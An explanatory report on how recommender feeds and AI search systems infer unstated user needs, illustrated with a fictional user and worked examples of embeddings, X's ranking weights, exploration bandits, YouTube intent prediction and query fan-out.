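# How AI-driven search and feeds serve needs that users do not state, and how they compete with interfaces built on stated intent

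## What is the difference between a stated intent and an unstated need?

A search engine responds to a typed or spoken request, while a feed is a continuing list of items that a platform chooses and orders, and it can start without any request. Both now use software that works out what a person probably wants from what that person and others did before. Older tools, such as folders, filters and subscriptions, need an instruction first.

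Suppose that Ruth, who lives in Leeds, has to be in York by nine the next morning. She opens a rail timetable, enters the two stations and the time, and gets a list of trains. Then she wants something good to watch, so she opens a streaming service, but she doesn't know what to type. "Something good" is neither a title nor a genre, and if a friend asked her what she meant, she would need a few minutes to work it out. The service suggests programmes anyway, based on what she and people with similar habits have watched, and she soon starts watching one.

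Her train request was a *stated intent*, which is what a person tells a system they want through a query, filter, subscription, setting or sentence. Her wish for the evening was an *unstated need*, an interest or want that a person has not expressed, and may be unable to express, but that behaviour can reveal. The timetable is an *intent-based interface*, which waits for a stated intent and carries it out. The rows of pictures come from a *recommender system*, software that picks a few items for a person out of a very large number, usually without a query. Most large recommender systems are *learned systems*, which choose items using a model trained on data rather than rules that the user can see.

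### From full instruction to none

Ruth's two screens are near opposite ends of a spectrum, with many other interfaces between them. The blog post *Navigate, don't search* (thesephist, 2022) places search boxes, folders, links and feeds on a spectrum from "all human work" to "all computer work". For questions about intent, it helps to use a similar scale that measures how much of the choice the person spells out and how much the system fills in.

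| Interface | What the person supplies | What the system fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search, a folder path, a web address | The precise words or the precise place | Almost nothing |
| Menus and filters | A pick from a list of options | The options themselves |
| Subscriptions, or followed accounts in time order | A standing choice of sources | Nothing item by item; the sources decide what to publish |
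| Ranked search | A few words | Which matches come first, and often what the words mean |
| A sentence to an AI system, or to a feed that takes instructions | A description of the result | The steps, the selection and whatever the sentence left out |
| A recommender feed | No instruction, only behaviour | The whole selection and its order |

A subscription is an instruction that a person gives once and a system carries out many times. Ranked search is the point on the line where the system's choices start to matter. Thousands of pages may contain the words Ruth typed, and their order determines which ones she reads.

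Web search has moved down the table, toward unstated needs. Broder's *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), which drew on work at the search engine AltaVista, described three generations. The first, around 1995 to 1997, relied mostly on the text on each page. The second, from 1998 or 1999, also used the links between pages and data on which results people clicked. The third was only emerging when Broder wrote, and aimed to serve "the need behind the query". A search for "San Francisco" might return a hotel reservation page, a map and the weather, even though the user hadn't asked for any of them.

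Lower rows in the table are not better than higher ones, and much depends on what the person already knows. A library reader who wants a particular book only loses time in a menu of subjects, while a reader who wants the news can hardly search for it by keyword, since news is almost by definition what she has not heard yet. Thesephist's essay argues that people are much better at choosing between a few options than at coming up with a query, and recommends designs that let them approach an answer step by step. This is a designer's judgement, not backed by measurements. The essay makes an exception for the web as a whole, where no scheme of folders or tags could cover everything and a text box is the natural choice.

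Real products usually fit several rows of the table at once. A streaming service may have a search box, genre menus, saved titles and several lists of recommendations on one screen. *A Survey on Intent-aware Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Zanker, 2024) explains the multiple lists as a practical way to handle uncertainty about what a visitor wants. Someone opening a music service may want a favourite album, background sound or a new artist, so the service offers lists for different possible purposes.

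### Why people leave needs unstated

Librarians knew this difficulty long before search engines existed. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor described four levels of a question. The *visceral need* is the actual need before the person has words for it, perhaps only "a vague sort of dissatisfaction". The *conscious need* is a description in the person's head, probably ambiguous and rambling. The *formalized need* is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms. The *compromised need* is the question as the person finally presents it, recast to suit what the files can provide.

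Ruth's need for a train stays almost the same at all four levels. She knows she has to be in York by nine, she can say so, and the timetable has a box for each part of the request. Her other wish, for something to watch, loses detail at every level. It begins as tiredness and a faint restlessness, then becomes a half-formed thought of something like the Danish series she liked last winter, but less grim, and not too long because she has an early start. Put formally, this might be a crime drama with short episodes and little violence. But she can give the streaming service only the word "crime" or a click on a genre, and either will bring up plenty that is grim, long and violent.

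According to Taylor, a skilled reference librarian works backwards with the inquirer, from the compromised question to the formalized need and, if possible, to the conscious one. The librarian asks about the subject, the reason for the inquiry, the person's background and what kind of answer would be acceptable. Taylor therefore treated an inquiry as a negotiable description of "an area of doubt", whereas conventional search treated it as a command. A recommender system is meant to infer the same early levels of need from behaviour, without an interview.

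Taylor's four levels describe questions, but he did not derive them from data. He interviewed special librarians and information specialists, whose clients tended to be highly motivated and critical, but he took the levels from earlier work and called them convenient points along a continuum. The levels explain why a query can be exactly what a person meant to type and still be a poor guide to what they want, but no one can use them to calculate how many needs go unstated.

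The information scientist Nicholas Belkin gave a reason why the early levels are hard to put into words. People look for information because they recognise that their knowledge is inadequate for some problem, a condition that Belkin, in work from 1980, called an *anomalous state of knowledge*. To specify what would repair it, they would need some of the knowledge they lack. In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) used this idea to criticise what they called the best-match principle, under which a system returns the text that most resembles a request. The principle assumes that users can specify what they require. It also assumes that a request and a document are the same sort of thing, which they thought equally unlikely because a document sets out what its author knows, while a request generally sets out what the user does not know.

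They then tried the idea on thirty-five people. They interviewed each one about a problem, converted the problem statements into networks of associated words, and sorted the networks by structure. Best-match retrieval looked appropriate for only two of the thirty-five problems. But this was a small feasibility study that relied on the researchers' intuitive reading of the networks, and it didn't measure how often people want only a simple fact, such as a train time.

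One of the three, Robert Oddy, had already built a system in the 1970s that worked without a query. His program, THOMAS, held a network of documents, subjects and authors. It showed the user documents and used their reactions to adjust its estimate of which part of the network might contain useful items. A modern feed works in broadly the same way, but it relies on what users watch and skip instead of deliberate replies.

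People who know what they want still have to find the right word for it. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people chose the same term was below 0.20. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18 and lists some of the verbs a person might try when getting rid of a file: remove, delete, erase, kill, omit, destroy, lose and trash.

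If a share pᵢ of people favour word i, two people picked at random agree with probability Σpᵢ². Five equally popular words would give agreement of 0.20. Where agreement was 0.18, the choices were as scattered as if people had picked among five to six equally popular words, and where it was 0.07, among about fourteen. A designer who names a command with whatever word comes to mind should therefore expect more than four out of five newcomers to fail to guess it on the first try.

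Accepting synonyms helps only partly. By Brennan's account of the same experiments, even twenty synonyms for one command raised the chance of a match to only about 80%. People also used the same word for different commands. In an application with 25 commands, two people who used the same word meant the same command only 15% of the time.

Brennan's experiments also showed that people adapt their wording to the machine. Participants typed questions to a simulated database system. When it questioned their term ("by college, do you mean school?"), they adopted its word at the next opportunity 94% of the time. When it answered correctly but used a different word, they switched to that word in 37% of later references. This is an example of Taylor's compromise, and it suggests that logs of past queries partly reflect what earlier tools would accept.

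Searching by meaning rather than by matching words has since greatly reduced the vocabulary problem. Belkin's later article, *Helping People Find What They Don't Know* (2000), gives an example of the problem, in which a search for "obituary" failed to find obituaries because they contain "died" and "survived by" but never the word itself.

A well-worded query can still leave out the purpose behind it. Broder divided web queries into three kinds by purpose. People use a *navigational* query to reach a particular site, such as an airline's home page, an *informational* query to find something to read, and a *transactional* query to do something such as shop or download a file. In a 2001 survey of AltaVista users with 3,190 valid replies, 24.5% of queries were navigational, and Broder estimated that 39% were informational and 36% transactional. He also classified 400 queries from the AltaVista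 log himself and found that 20% were navigational, 48% informational and 30% transactional.

The proportions are not settled. In *Determining the informational, navigational, and transactional intent of Web queries*, Jansen, Booth and Spink (2008) used software to classify more than 1.5 million queries and counted over 80% as informational and about 10% each as navigational and transactional. Some of the gap between studies may reflect different engines and years, but much of it probably comes from how each study sorted queries. Broder called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". A person who types "York" knows whether they mean the trains, the city or the university, but the query doesn't show which.

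"Unstated" covers at least two situations. Sometimes the person could say what they want but has not, for lack of the right word or the patience to type it out. Ruth, for example, could have mentioned the early start. In other cases the person does not yet know what they want, and finds out only by seeing things and reacting to them. An easier way of giving instructions would help in the first situation but much less in the second, where the person needs suggestions before they can give instructions. The difference matters a great deal for the *steerable feed*, a learned feed that also takes instructions from the user, often in ordinary language.

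### Another meaning of "intent-based"

Designers of AI products have lately used "intent-based" in a different sense, for interfaces where the user describes a result and leaves the steps to the computer. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen helped to set this usage. His *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years* (2023) contrasted this *intent-based outcome specification* with *command-based* interaction, where the user tells the computer each step. Smashing Magazine's *The Death Of The Button* (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a non-stop flight to Chicago next weekend for under $300. The software replaces ten steps of clicking with one proposal.

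Nielsen's scheme also includes the *noncommand* system, which acts as a side effect of what the user was already doing. He uses the example of unlocking a car. Turning a key is a command, and saying "I want the car to be unlocked" specifies an outcome, but a car that unlocks when somebody pulls the handle needs no statement of intent. A recommender feed resembles the door handle. Ruth watches an episode because she wants to watch it, and doing so also changes the rows she sees tomorrow.

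This report treats exact search and folders as the standard examples of an intent-based interface, because they carry out what the person stated and add little of their own. Nielsen would class them as command-based. A prompt to an AI system is also a stated intent, but a learned system interprets it and fills the gaps, which can be large, so it stands towards the lower end of the table. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping* (May 2026), Nielsen wrote that a prompt "is not intent", only a first rough attempt to express it. He listed what a prompt tends to omit, including the tradeoffs, the context of use and the failures that the user would find unacceptable.

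Putting a need into words also takes effort. Smashing Magazine's *Design Patterns For AI Interfaces* (2025) criticizes chatbots for leaving that effort to the user. Nielsen calls this the articulation barrier, and in 2023 he thought it likely that half the population of rich countries could not write well enough to get good results from the chatbots then available. He inferred this from general literacy research and did not test it on chatbot users. His *Intent by Discovery* (March 2026) argues that designers should not assume users know what they want and should let them find out by reacting to alternatives, which is close to what Taylor and Oddy proposed.

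In research on recommender systems, "intent" can include motivations and goals that users have not stated. Jannach and Zanker's survey defines an "intent-aware" recommender as one designed to capture the user's current motivations and goals. They note that the true intent is usually unknown and that the system infers it from observed actions. In some of the papers they reviewed, "intent" meant little more than the last few things a user clicked.

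### The argument in five claims

These distinctions feed into an argument about where search and feeds are heading. It has five claims.

1. Many needs are unstated.
2. Behaviour carries information about those needs.
3. Learned systems exploit that information, and people use them more as a result.
4. Intent-based interfaces then lose ground.
5. The people whom this leaves dissatisfied could support a rival product.

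The research on libraries and queries makes it hard to deny that some needs go unstated. How many do is a separate question, and the answer surely varies with the task. Broder's navigational searchers, for example, already had a particular site in mind, and so, in effect, did Ruth with her timetable.

The difficulty with the second claim is working out what the behaviour is evidence of. Economists call a preference inferred from what a person does a *revealed preference*, and one the person reports when asked a *stated preference*. If Ruth watches three episodes and goes to bed at one, she may have had a splendid evening, or she may have meant to stop after the first episode and will regret it in the morning, and her behaviour fits both equally well.

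The third claim concerns *engagement*, meaning measured use such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. It could be true even if users were no better off, because watch time rises by the same amount in both versions of Ruth's evening. The argument needs only this rise in use to get from the third claim to the fourth, but the rise is not enough to show that learned systems win because they serve people better.

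The fourth claim also doesn't follow from the third by logic alone. Timetables and feeds can coexist, as they do for Ruth. The older tools will lose ground only if users drift away from them or companies demote them, and there are reasons to expect some of both. Taylor cited research from the 1960s in which ease of access to an information system mattered more to users than the amount or quality of what they could get from it, and a feed that requires no input is very easy to access.

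In *We've been put in the vibe space*, Boykis (2024) describes opening Instagram's search to find a video of a trained raven from a couple of weeks before. Meta had added its AI model to the search bar, which now suggested that she learn about K-pop. She had a stated intent and wanted plain keyword search to carry it out. One user's irritation is weak evidence of a trend, but it shows how a tool can be displaced without anyone choosing to give it up. It is easy to overlook the value of a tool that predictably does the same thing each time until it is displaced.

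The fifth claim depends on what the dissatisfied people want. One possibility is *attention clarity*, a working label, not an established term, for knowing what one's attention is going to and having chosen it. *Push and Pull* (2024) offers a related but more formal framework, which measures how much a platform lets each user pull information into their own attention and push information into the attention of others. Ruth has a great deal of pull with her timetable and less on her home screen, though she can always pick a different row there.

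People can want control without being willing to do the work it requires. Belkin's 2000 article reports two experiments from Rutgers University on software that suggests better search terms. In the first, people who knew how the software worked and chose which terms to add got consistently better results than people who only marked documents as relevant and left the rest to the system. They also preferred having the control, by a wide margin. In the second, people could influence the suggested terms only by first judging documents, and they were willing to give up that influence to save the effort. Belkin interpreted the results to mean that people keep control over the task they care about and give it up in subsidiary tasks, provided they have some trust in the system. A rival product that sells control therefore depends on customers who see choosing what to watch or read as part of the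 task they care about.

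## How does a feed learn interests that nobody stated?

Ruth never told her streaming service that she would enjoy a series about restoring old boats, and it hadn't occurred to her either. A recommender system can still find that series using records of what she and other people watched. Most large systems first log behaviour and turn people and items into lists of numbers. They then retrieve hundreds of candidates, rank them, show a few, and log the response for the next round.

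### From a log to a list of numbers

A useful log records what people ignored as well as what they chose. The Chinese video company Kuaishou continuously trains its advertising recommender on impressions (records that an item appeared on someone's screen), clicks, watch time and conversions such as purchases, according to *Recommendation as Generation* (2026). Without impressions, a company couldn't tell a video that a user ignored from one the user never saw.

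An early and still common way to use such a log is *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of people with similar records. Suppose 5% of all subscribers have watched the boat series, but 30% of those who finished Ruth's Danish crime series have. Once Ruth finishes the crime series, the service can estimate that she is six times as likely as the average subscriber to watch the boat series, even if nobody has described either programme or explained the link.

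Jannach and Zanker point out that Amazon's "Customers who bought ... also bought" lists may contain alternatives to an item or accessories for it, and the method doesn't capture which the shopper is looking for.

Counting overlaps works badly when there are millions of items, because most pairs have few viewers in common. Learned systems therefore give each user and item an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar ones close together. Training starts from arbitrary numbers and adjusts them until they predict the behaviour in the log. Two programmes that attract similar viewers end up with similar lists, even if nobody has watched both.

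The social network X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code and notes that show how its main feed, For You, uses embeddings. One neural network turns a user's history into an embedding, and another turns each post into one. The system then retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest *dot product* with the user's, which it calculates by multiplying the two embeddings number by number and adding up the results.

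In a simple example with two numbers per list, Ruth's list is (2, 1). The list for item A, another crime drama, is (1, 0), and the list for item B, the boat series, is (0.5, 2).

- A scores (2 × 1) + (1 × 0) = 2.
- B scores (2 × 0.5) + (1 × 2) = 3.

The service shows Ruth B, although she never named its subject. Her second number came from programmes she had finished, which share some of their audience with the boat series. Real embeddings are much longer (a small demonstration model that X released uses 256 numbers), and a single number in the list usually has no meaning anyone could name.

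Now suppose that Ruth skips B. A common training rule moves a user's list towards items she watches and away from items she skips:

new list = old list + step × (outcome − prediction) × item's list

The outcome is 1 if Ruth watches and 0 if she skips. The logistic function, the standard way to convert a score into a probability, turns B's score of 3 into a prediction of about 0.95. With a step of 0.42, the correction for a skip is 0.42 × (0 − 0.95), or about −0.4. The service subtracts 0.4 times B's list from Ruth's, which moves hers to (1.8, 0.2). A now scores 1.8 and B scores 1.3, so A comes first.

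If she had watched B, her list would have moved only to about (2.01, 1.04), because the service had already predicted that she would. Unexpected responses change the list much more than expected ones. The skip also affects programmes that Ruth has not seen. The score for one at (0, 1), perhaps about thatching roofs, drops from 1 to 0.2. Production systems usually take smaller steps, average over many responses, and adjust the items' lists too.

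X released another version of its code in August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of that code, found that X combines a lasting embedding for each user with that user's recent actions. A change of habits should therefore alter the candidate posts fairly soon without erasing the influence of earlier habits.

### Retrieving hundreds and ranking them

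A service with millions of items can't run its most demanding model on all of them each time somebody opens the app. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, in which a first stage narrows millions of candidates to a few hundred, a ranking stage cuts these to a few dozen, and a final stage arranges the page. According to JOPR, X gathers a few thousand posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares in case later checks remove some.

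Stated intent still affects which posts X considers. X takes some candidates from accounts the user follows and finds the rest by searching everyone else's posts. It then removes posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three ways a post can reach people. It can go to subscribers, spread through a network of people who reshare it, or go to whoever an algorithm predicts will engage with it. Almost every platform mixes the three, though TikTok relies almost entirely on the algorithm. Ranking matters even in a feed of followed accounts, since Instagram reported that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

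The ranking stage usually predicts several actions separately and then combines them. X's notes give the formula as

score = Σ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

where P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, such as liking it, replying or blocking its author, and wᵢ is the weight that X gives the action. The notes list fifteen actions, and JOPR counted about sixty predictions in the August version, including how many seconds the person will look at the post.

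The model learns the probabilities from data, but the platform chooses the weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick gives the December 2026 weights as 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested". The table shows how two invented posts score with these weights, and how they score with the "not interested" weight halved. Both sets of scores ignore all other actions.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score with half the penalty |
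|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Post 2 | 5% | 0.01% | 0.030 | 0.033 |

Post 2 ranks above Post 1 under X's weights, but halving the penalty reverses the order, even with the same predictions about the user. Mick, who like JOPR used an AI model to help read the code, found that X had raised this penalty in several steps from 43.2 in August.

Other weights have changed much more. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reported that in 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet, and a like counted half as much as a retweet. So a reply had 54 times the weight of a like in 2023, compared with ten times in August 2026.

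JOPR explains that the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report a post, not the number of likes or reports the post has already received. That chance is normally tiny, and a rare action needs a large weight to affect the order. So the August weights don't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, a figure people got by dividing 234 by 0.5.

Narayanan's essay explains that platforms predict engagement because they get an immediate response to every post they show. A company may care about revenue or about whether people come back next month, but it has no good way to trace either to one post in one feed. The choice of which response to count can change what people make. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, which led to a flood of clickbait thumbnails. It then switched to expected watch time.

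Twitter's 2023 formula apparently left out pauses, which Narayanan welcomed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. He argued that rewarding pauses would promote trashy material that people can't help staring at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 code does reward them, at 0.004 points for each predicted second. If the code uses the plain number of seconds, a ten-second look adds 0.04 points, as much as an 8% chance of a like. That could easily decide the order of posts for people who rarely press like.

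### Items shown partly to learn

After the skip, a service that always shows the top-scoring item will not offer Ruth the boat series again unless something else changes her numbers. It may never get evidence of whether she skipped the series because she dislikes boats or because the phone rang. *Exploration* means showing some items partly to learn how people respond to them, even though other items have higher predicted scores.

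New posts need exploration most because collaborative filtering has no audience data for them yet. X's August code could move one post up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed if the post had fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, according to Mick, X had raised the author limit to 50,000 followers and tested such posts only on people who read their language.

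A *multi-armed bandit* is a more systematic method, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 viewers liked one video, and 2 of 10 liked a newer one. The newer video has the worse record, but its true like rate could well be higher, because ten viewers are too few for a reliable estimate. One version of the method randomly draws a plausible like rate for each video, based on its record, and shows the video with the higher draw. If every rate was equally plausible at the start, the newer video gets the higher draw about three times in ten. As more viewers respond, the range of plausible rates narrows, and the feed either keeps showing the newer video or drops it. X's August code contains a bandit of this kind, but it was off by default.

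Exploration shows some people weaker items than they would otherwise see. They benefit too if the service learns something about their tastes, but much of what it learns from a new post helps it serve other people.

### A screen that shows one video at a time

How much the system can learn from a response also depends on the design of the screen. In *Seeing Like an Algorithm* (2020), the technology writer Eugene Wei uses this to explain why TikTok's recommendations were so accurate. He reports that most experts doubted TikTok had made any unusual advance in its algorithms, and he credits an app designed to give an ordinary algorithm unusually good data.

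TikTok opens to a video that fills the screen and starts playing, so whatever the user does next is a response to that video. Letting it loop or sharing it suggests interest, while swiping away early suggests a lack of it. If the user taps the soundtrack to see other videos that use it, the system also learns which part appealed to them. According to Wei, TikTok's staff and image-recognition software had already labelled the video's subject, setting and effects, so the system could connect the response to those features too.

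Wei advised designers, "To serve your users best, first serve the algorithm", but a scrolling feed gives the algorithm unclear evidence of what people like. It shows several posts at once and lets people flick past many more, so the system can't detect which one they looked at. If they press nothing, it can't determine whether they liked what they saw. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter mostly offered buttons for approval, so boredom left little trace until people opened the app less often, and by then it was hard to work out which posts had put them off.

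Wei wrote as an outsider and had no experiment comparing the two layouts. His explanation fits Narayanan's view that data matters much more than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than the same algorithm trained on two different datasets. Scrolling feeds have also narrowed the gap since 2020. X, for example, predicts viewing time.

Wei admitted that showing one item at a time adds friction, though he thought better recommendations could make up for it. People also can't look over a list and pick from it. Ruth's streaming service lets her compare a dozen pictures before she chooses one, which gives her more control but gives the service only a weak signal of her interest in the other eleven.

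### Models that read a history in order

A pair of numbers such as (2, 1) sums up Ruth's tastes but doesn't show when she acquired them. Someone who watched crime all winter and boats all week could have the same pair as someone who did the reverse. *Sequence models* keep the order of events and predict what comes next. X now ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, and Social Media Today reports that it analyses the last 128 posts the user engaged with.

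X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature, meaning the measures of relevance that engineers designed, and most other hand-made rules. But people still set much of what happens after the model makes its predictions. In the August version, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third post keeps 43.75%, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%.

*Generative recommenders* produce a recommendation directly instead of scoring a list of candidates. In a common design, every item has a *semantic ID*, a short sequence of codes, and similar items share the first few codes. The model uses the user's history to predict the codes one at a time, much as a chatbot writes a sentence word by word. For Ruth, the first code might cover programmes about crafts, the second might narrow it to boats, and the last would identify one series.

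*RecoGEM* (2026) describes a generative recommendation system that had run for more than nine months, serving an average of 400 million daily users across search, advertising and recommendations. It answered 99% of requests in under 35 milliseconds.

Kuaishou also uses the interests it infers to make new advertising videos. *Recommendation as Generation* describes a system in which one model predicts what a user will respond to and another generates a video to match. Generating a video takes far longer than predicting an interest, so the system immediately shows the closest video it already has and queues the missing one to be generated for later viewers. The company no longer has to wait for somebody else to make a suitable video.

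Feeds can also prompt searches. *OneBar* (2026) describes a model that writes a suggested search query at the bottom of a short video while the user watches. The model replaces a system that retrieved and ranked existing queries, and it must respond within about 20 to 30 milliseconds. When a user taps the suggestion, the query looks like any other stated intent, even though the platform chose the words.

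### Predicting whether a visitor wants something new

Most of these systems predict which item a person will choose. Wang and colleagues, who worked mainly at Google, tried predicting a visitor's broader intent on YouTube. Before arranging the landing page, their system estimated whether the visitor wanted familiar creators or new ones. Wang told Stanford Report, in *Behavioral insights enhance AI-driven recommendations*, that even when a platform can't predict the particular video someone watches on a Saturday night, the habit of "seeking novelty on Saturday nights" can still be predictable.

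The model used past viewing, the length of the current session, how much of each video the person finished, the time of day and the day of the week. YouTube retrained it every six hours. The researchers paired visits in which people chose a new creator with visits in which they didn't. In 73% of pairs, the model gave a higher probability of choosing a new creator to the visit in which it happened, compared with 50% for random guessing. People were more likely to try new creators late in a long session, and less likely if they tended to watch long videos and finish them. Predictions for one person varied a lot within a day, but the daily averages were fairly stable.

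The final stage then fills the page from the top. For each place, it multiplies a video's existing quality score by p^γ, where p is the probability that the video will satisfy the visitor, given the predicted intents, and γ is a small exponent. After each choice, it recalculates as if the visitor had rejected that video.

Suppose the chance that a visitor wants something new is 0.6, and the first video comes from a new creator. A visitor who wants something new would enjoy it with probability 0.3, and a visitor who wants familiar creators would not pick it. By Bayes' rule, if the visitor rejects the video, the chance that they want something new falls to (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4), or about 0.51. This makes a familiar creator a stronger choice for second place, so the page will usually include both new and familiar creators.

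The researchers compared this version of YouTube with the normal one in a live experiment. Daily users rose by 0.05%, or one extra user for every 2,000, and a measure they called overall user enjoyment rose by 0.09%. Both increases were statistically significant. The researchers consider even a small rise valuable because daily use of large platforms is close to its ceiling, and the normal version already included other methods for adding variety and new creators.

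Viewing patterns also changed as intended. Among visits around the 80th percentile for predicted chance of exploring, the new version showed about as many videos from new creators as the old one, but people watched 4% more of them. People returned more often to creators they had just discovered. In separate tests, the method worked with other kinds of intent. Predicting which creators a visitor wanted raised daily use by another 0.05%, and predicting whether they wanted long or short videos raised enjoyment by 0.06%.

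More variety increased daily use only up to a point. As γ rose from 0.005 to 0.04, people watched a wider range of topics and more new creators, but the predicted relevance of the videos fell steadily. Daily use peaked at a γ of about 0.02. At that value, doubling the probability that a video fits the visitor's intent raises its score by only 1.4%, so the intent prediction mainly affects the ranking of videos whose quality scores are already close. This may be one reason the gains were small.

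The experiment is good evidence that predicting a visitor's general aim can improve a page by YouTube's own measures. It is harder to judge how much visitors gained, because the enjoyment measure combines survey answers with time spent and checks on quality, and YouTube disclosed neither the measure's exact definition nor the length of the test. The data also don't fully support the word "intent", because the researchers did not ask anyone what they wanted. They labelled a visitor as exploring if the person watched a video from a new creator, so someone who came for something new, found nothing appealing and settled for an old favourite was labelled as wanting the familiar.

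YouTube has since corrected for familiarity in another way. *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes adjusting the scores that predict user satisfaction, using measures such as how often and how recently a person has watched similar material. After the change, viewers spent a larger share of their watch time on videos that were new to them, and total watch time did not fall. This suggests that the earlier scores had overrated familiar videos, at least as a way to keep people watching.

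### What behaviour cannot show

Suppose a video of a flooded railway line stays on Ruth's screen for forty seconds. The log records the same forty seconds whether she finds the video fascinating, is checking if it shows the line to York, or has gone to put the kettle on.

Large amounts of data solve only part of this problem. People leave the room during all sorts of videos, so those pauses largely average out. The effects of horror and outrage don't average out, because particular videos provoke them in many viewers. A system that has only viewing times will learn that such a video holds attention, but it cannot learn that many viewers wish they hadn't watched it.

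Many systems represent a user's intent with hidden variables that the model infers, and Jannach and Zanker warn that it may be unclear whether these correspond to any purpose a person would recognise. They also describe a Spotify study that found that the signals that help predict satisfaction differ with the listener's intent. Someone looking for new artists might skip twenty songs and still be happy, while someone who wanted background music for cooking would be annoyed after three, so a service that mistakes one for the other will misinterpret their skips.

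A log also contains no reactions to things the service never showed. Ruth might have loved a programme that isn't in the catalogue, or might have preferred to go to bed, but the service can record only what she did with the choices on her screen.

Even a correct prediction doesn't show where the interest came from. *OneBar* notes that in short-video feeds, the video people are watching often makes them want to search. If Ruth taps a suggested search for boatyards near Whitby, the platform learns that she is curious about them now, but not whether she was curious before she opened the app.

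## How does an AI search system deal with a vague request?

Suppose Ruth wants a present for her father's seventieth birthday next month and searches for "gift for a father who has everything". Her query states an intent, so the search system has more to work with than a feed would. But the query leaves out his interests, her budget, and whether "everything" means that he is rich or only that he never asks for anything. To return a useful list, the system has to fill these gaps, and the results depend heavily on how it does so.

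### Matching words

Keyword search finds pages that contain the words in the query and gives rarer words more weight. One common weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. If 20,000 out of a million pages contain "gift", 50,000 contain "father" and 200,000 contain "everything", the weights are 3.9, 3.0 and 1.6. The other words in Ruth's query appear on almost every page, so their weights are close to zero.

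A local history page about a man whose father left everything to the parish as a gift contains all three words and scores 8.5. A shopping guide called "Presents for the dad who has it all" contains none of them and scores about zero. The system has added almost nothing to what Ruth typed, and the result doesn't help her.

*Query expansion* adds related words to the query. If the system accepts "presents" for "gift" and "dad" for "father", the shopping guide's score rises to 6.9. These synonyms can come from a dictionary or from other people's searches, since people who get poor results for one word often try another straight away.

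*Query relaxation* drops words from a request, usually because too few pages contain all of them. If the system drops "everything", which has the lowest weight, the parish page also scores 6.9. A record of earlier searchers' clicks could then put the shopping guide first. Ruth would get a better page, but the system would have dropped the hardest part of her request, which was the reason she needed help.

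Longer requests make the problem worse because they contain more words that a good page might lack. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) notes that keyword engines handle wordy queries poorly. People have learned to write for these engines, as in Boykis's example of a shopper who types "adidas sneakers white size 6 small" and leaves out why they want the shoes.

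### Comparing meanings

Embedding search gives the query and each page an embedding, as a feed does with users and videos, and returns the pages closest to the query. The model learns these embeddings from large amounts of ordinary text, and often from records of which pages people chose after which queries. The shopping guide is now close to Ruth's request, and the parish page is far from it. Google tells website owners that its systems can recognise a relevant page "even when there is no exact match" with the query.

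The system adds the usual meaning of the phrase. If people who write or click on "has everything" are mostly interested in gadgets and engraved whisky glasses, Ruth's request will end up near those, whether or not her father is typical. A shop could also use Ruth's history by moving the query's embedding towards her own. That might help when she buys a coat for herself, but her taste for Danish crime dramas reveals very little about what her father would like.

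Comparing meanings can also blur exact limits. "Under £50" and "under £500" are similar phrases, so the closest match might cost ten times what Ruth can spend. Many services therefore combine embeddings with keywords and filters.

A language model can set the search filters. The programmer Simon Willison describes a demonstration by the search specialist Doug Turnbull, in which a small model converted "red loveseat" into an item type and a colour. Willison found that another model could do this for about a thousandth of a cent, though a very small one labelled the loveseat a sofa. Ruth's request is harder to convert because, while a shop might have a filter for price, it is unlikely to have one for products that suit a father who has everything.

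### Turning one request into many searches

Google's AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, are summaries written by a language model at the top of many results pages. Its AI Mode, introduced in the US in 2025, lets people search by conversing with a language model. Both can use *query fan-out*, in which a model writes several related queries and runs them at the same time. Google's example is "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The person didn't say whether they would use weedkiller, so the system searches for both options.

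For Ruth, a model might run searches like these, each of which assumes something she didn't type.

| Possible search | What it assumes | Where the assumption comes from |
|---|---|---|
| "experience days for dads" | He would rather do something than own something | The model's general knowledge of what "has everything" tends to mean |
| "best-selling gifts for dads" | He will like what other fathers like | Other people's purchases |
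| "model railway kits under £60" | He likes trains, and she has a budget | Ruth's earlier conversations |

The system then retrieves pages for each search and writes an answer from them, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. It can also use specialised data. Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode* reports that Google's sources include the Shopping Graph, its database of products. According to PPC Land, the Google executive Nick Fox said that one request could become hundreds or even thousands of smaller queries. Ruth might see only six suggestions, with no sign of which interpretations the model dropped.

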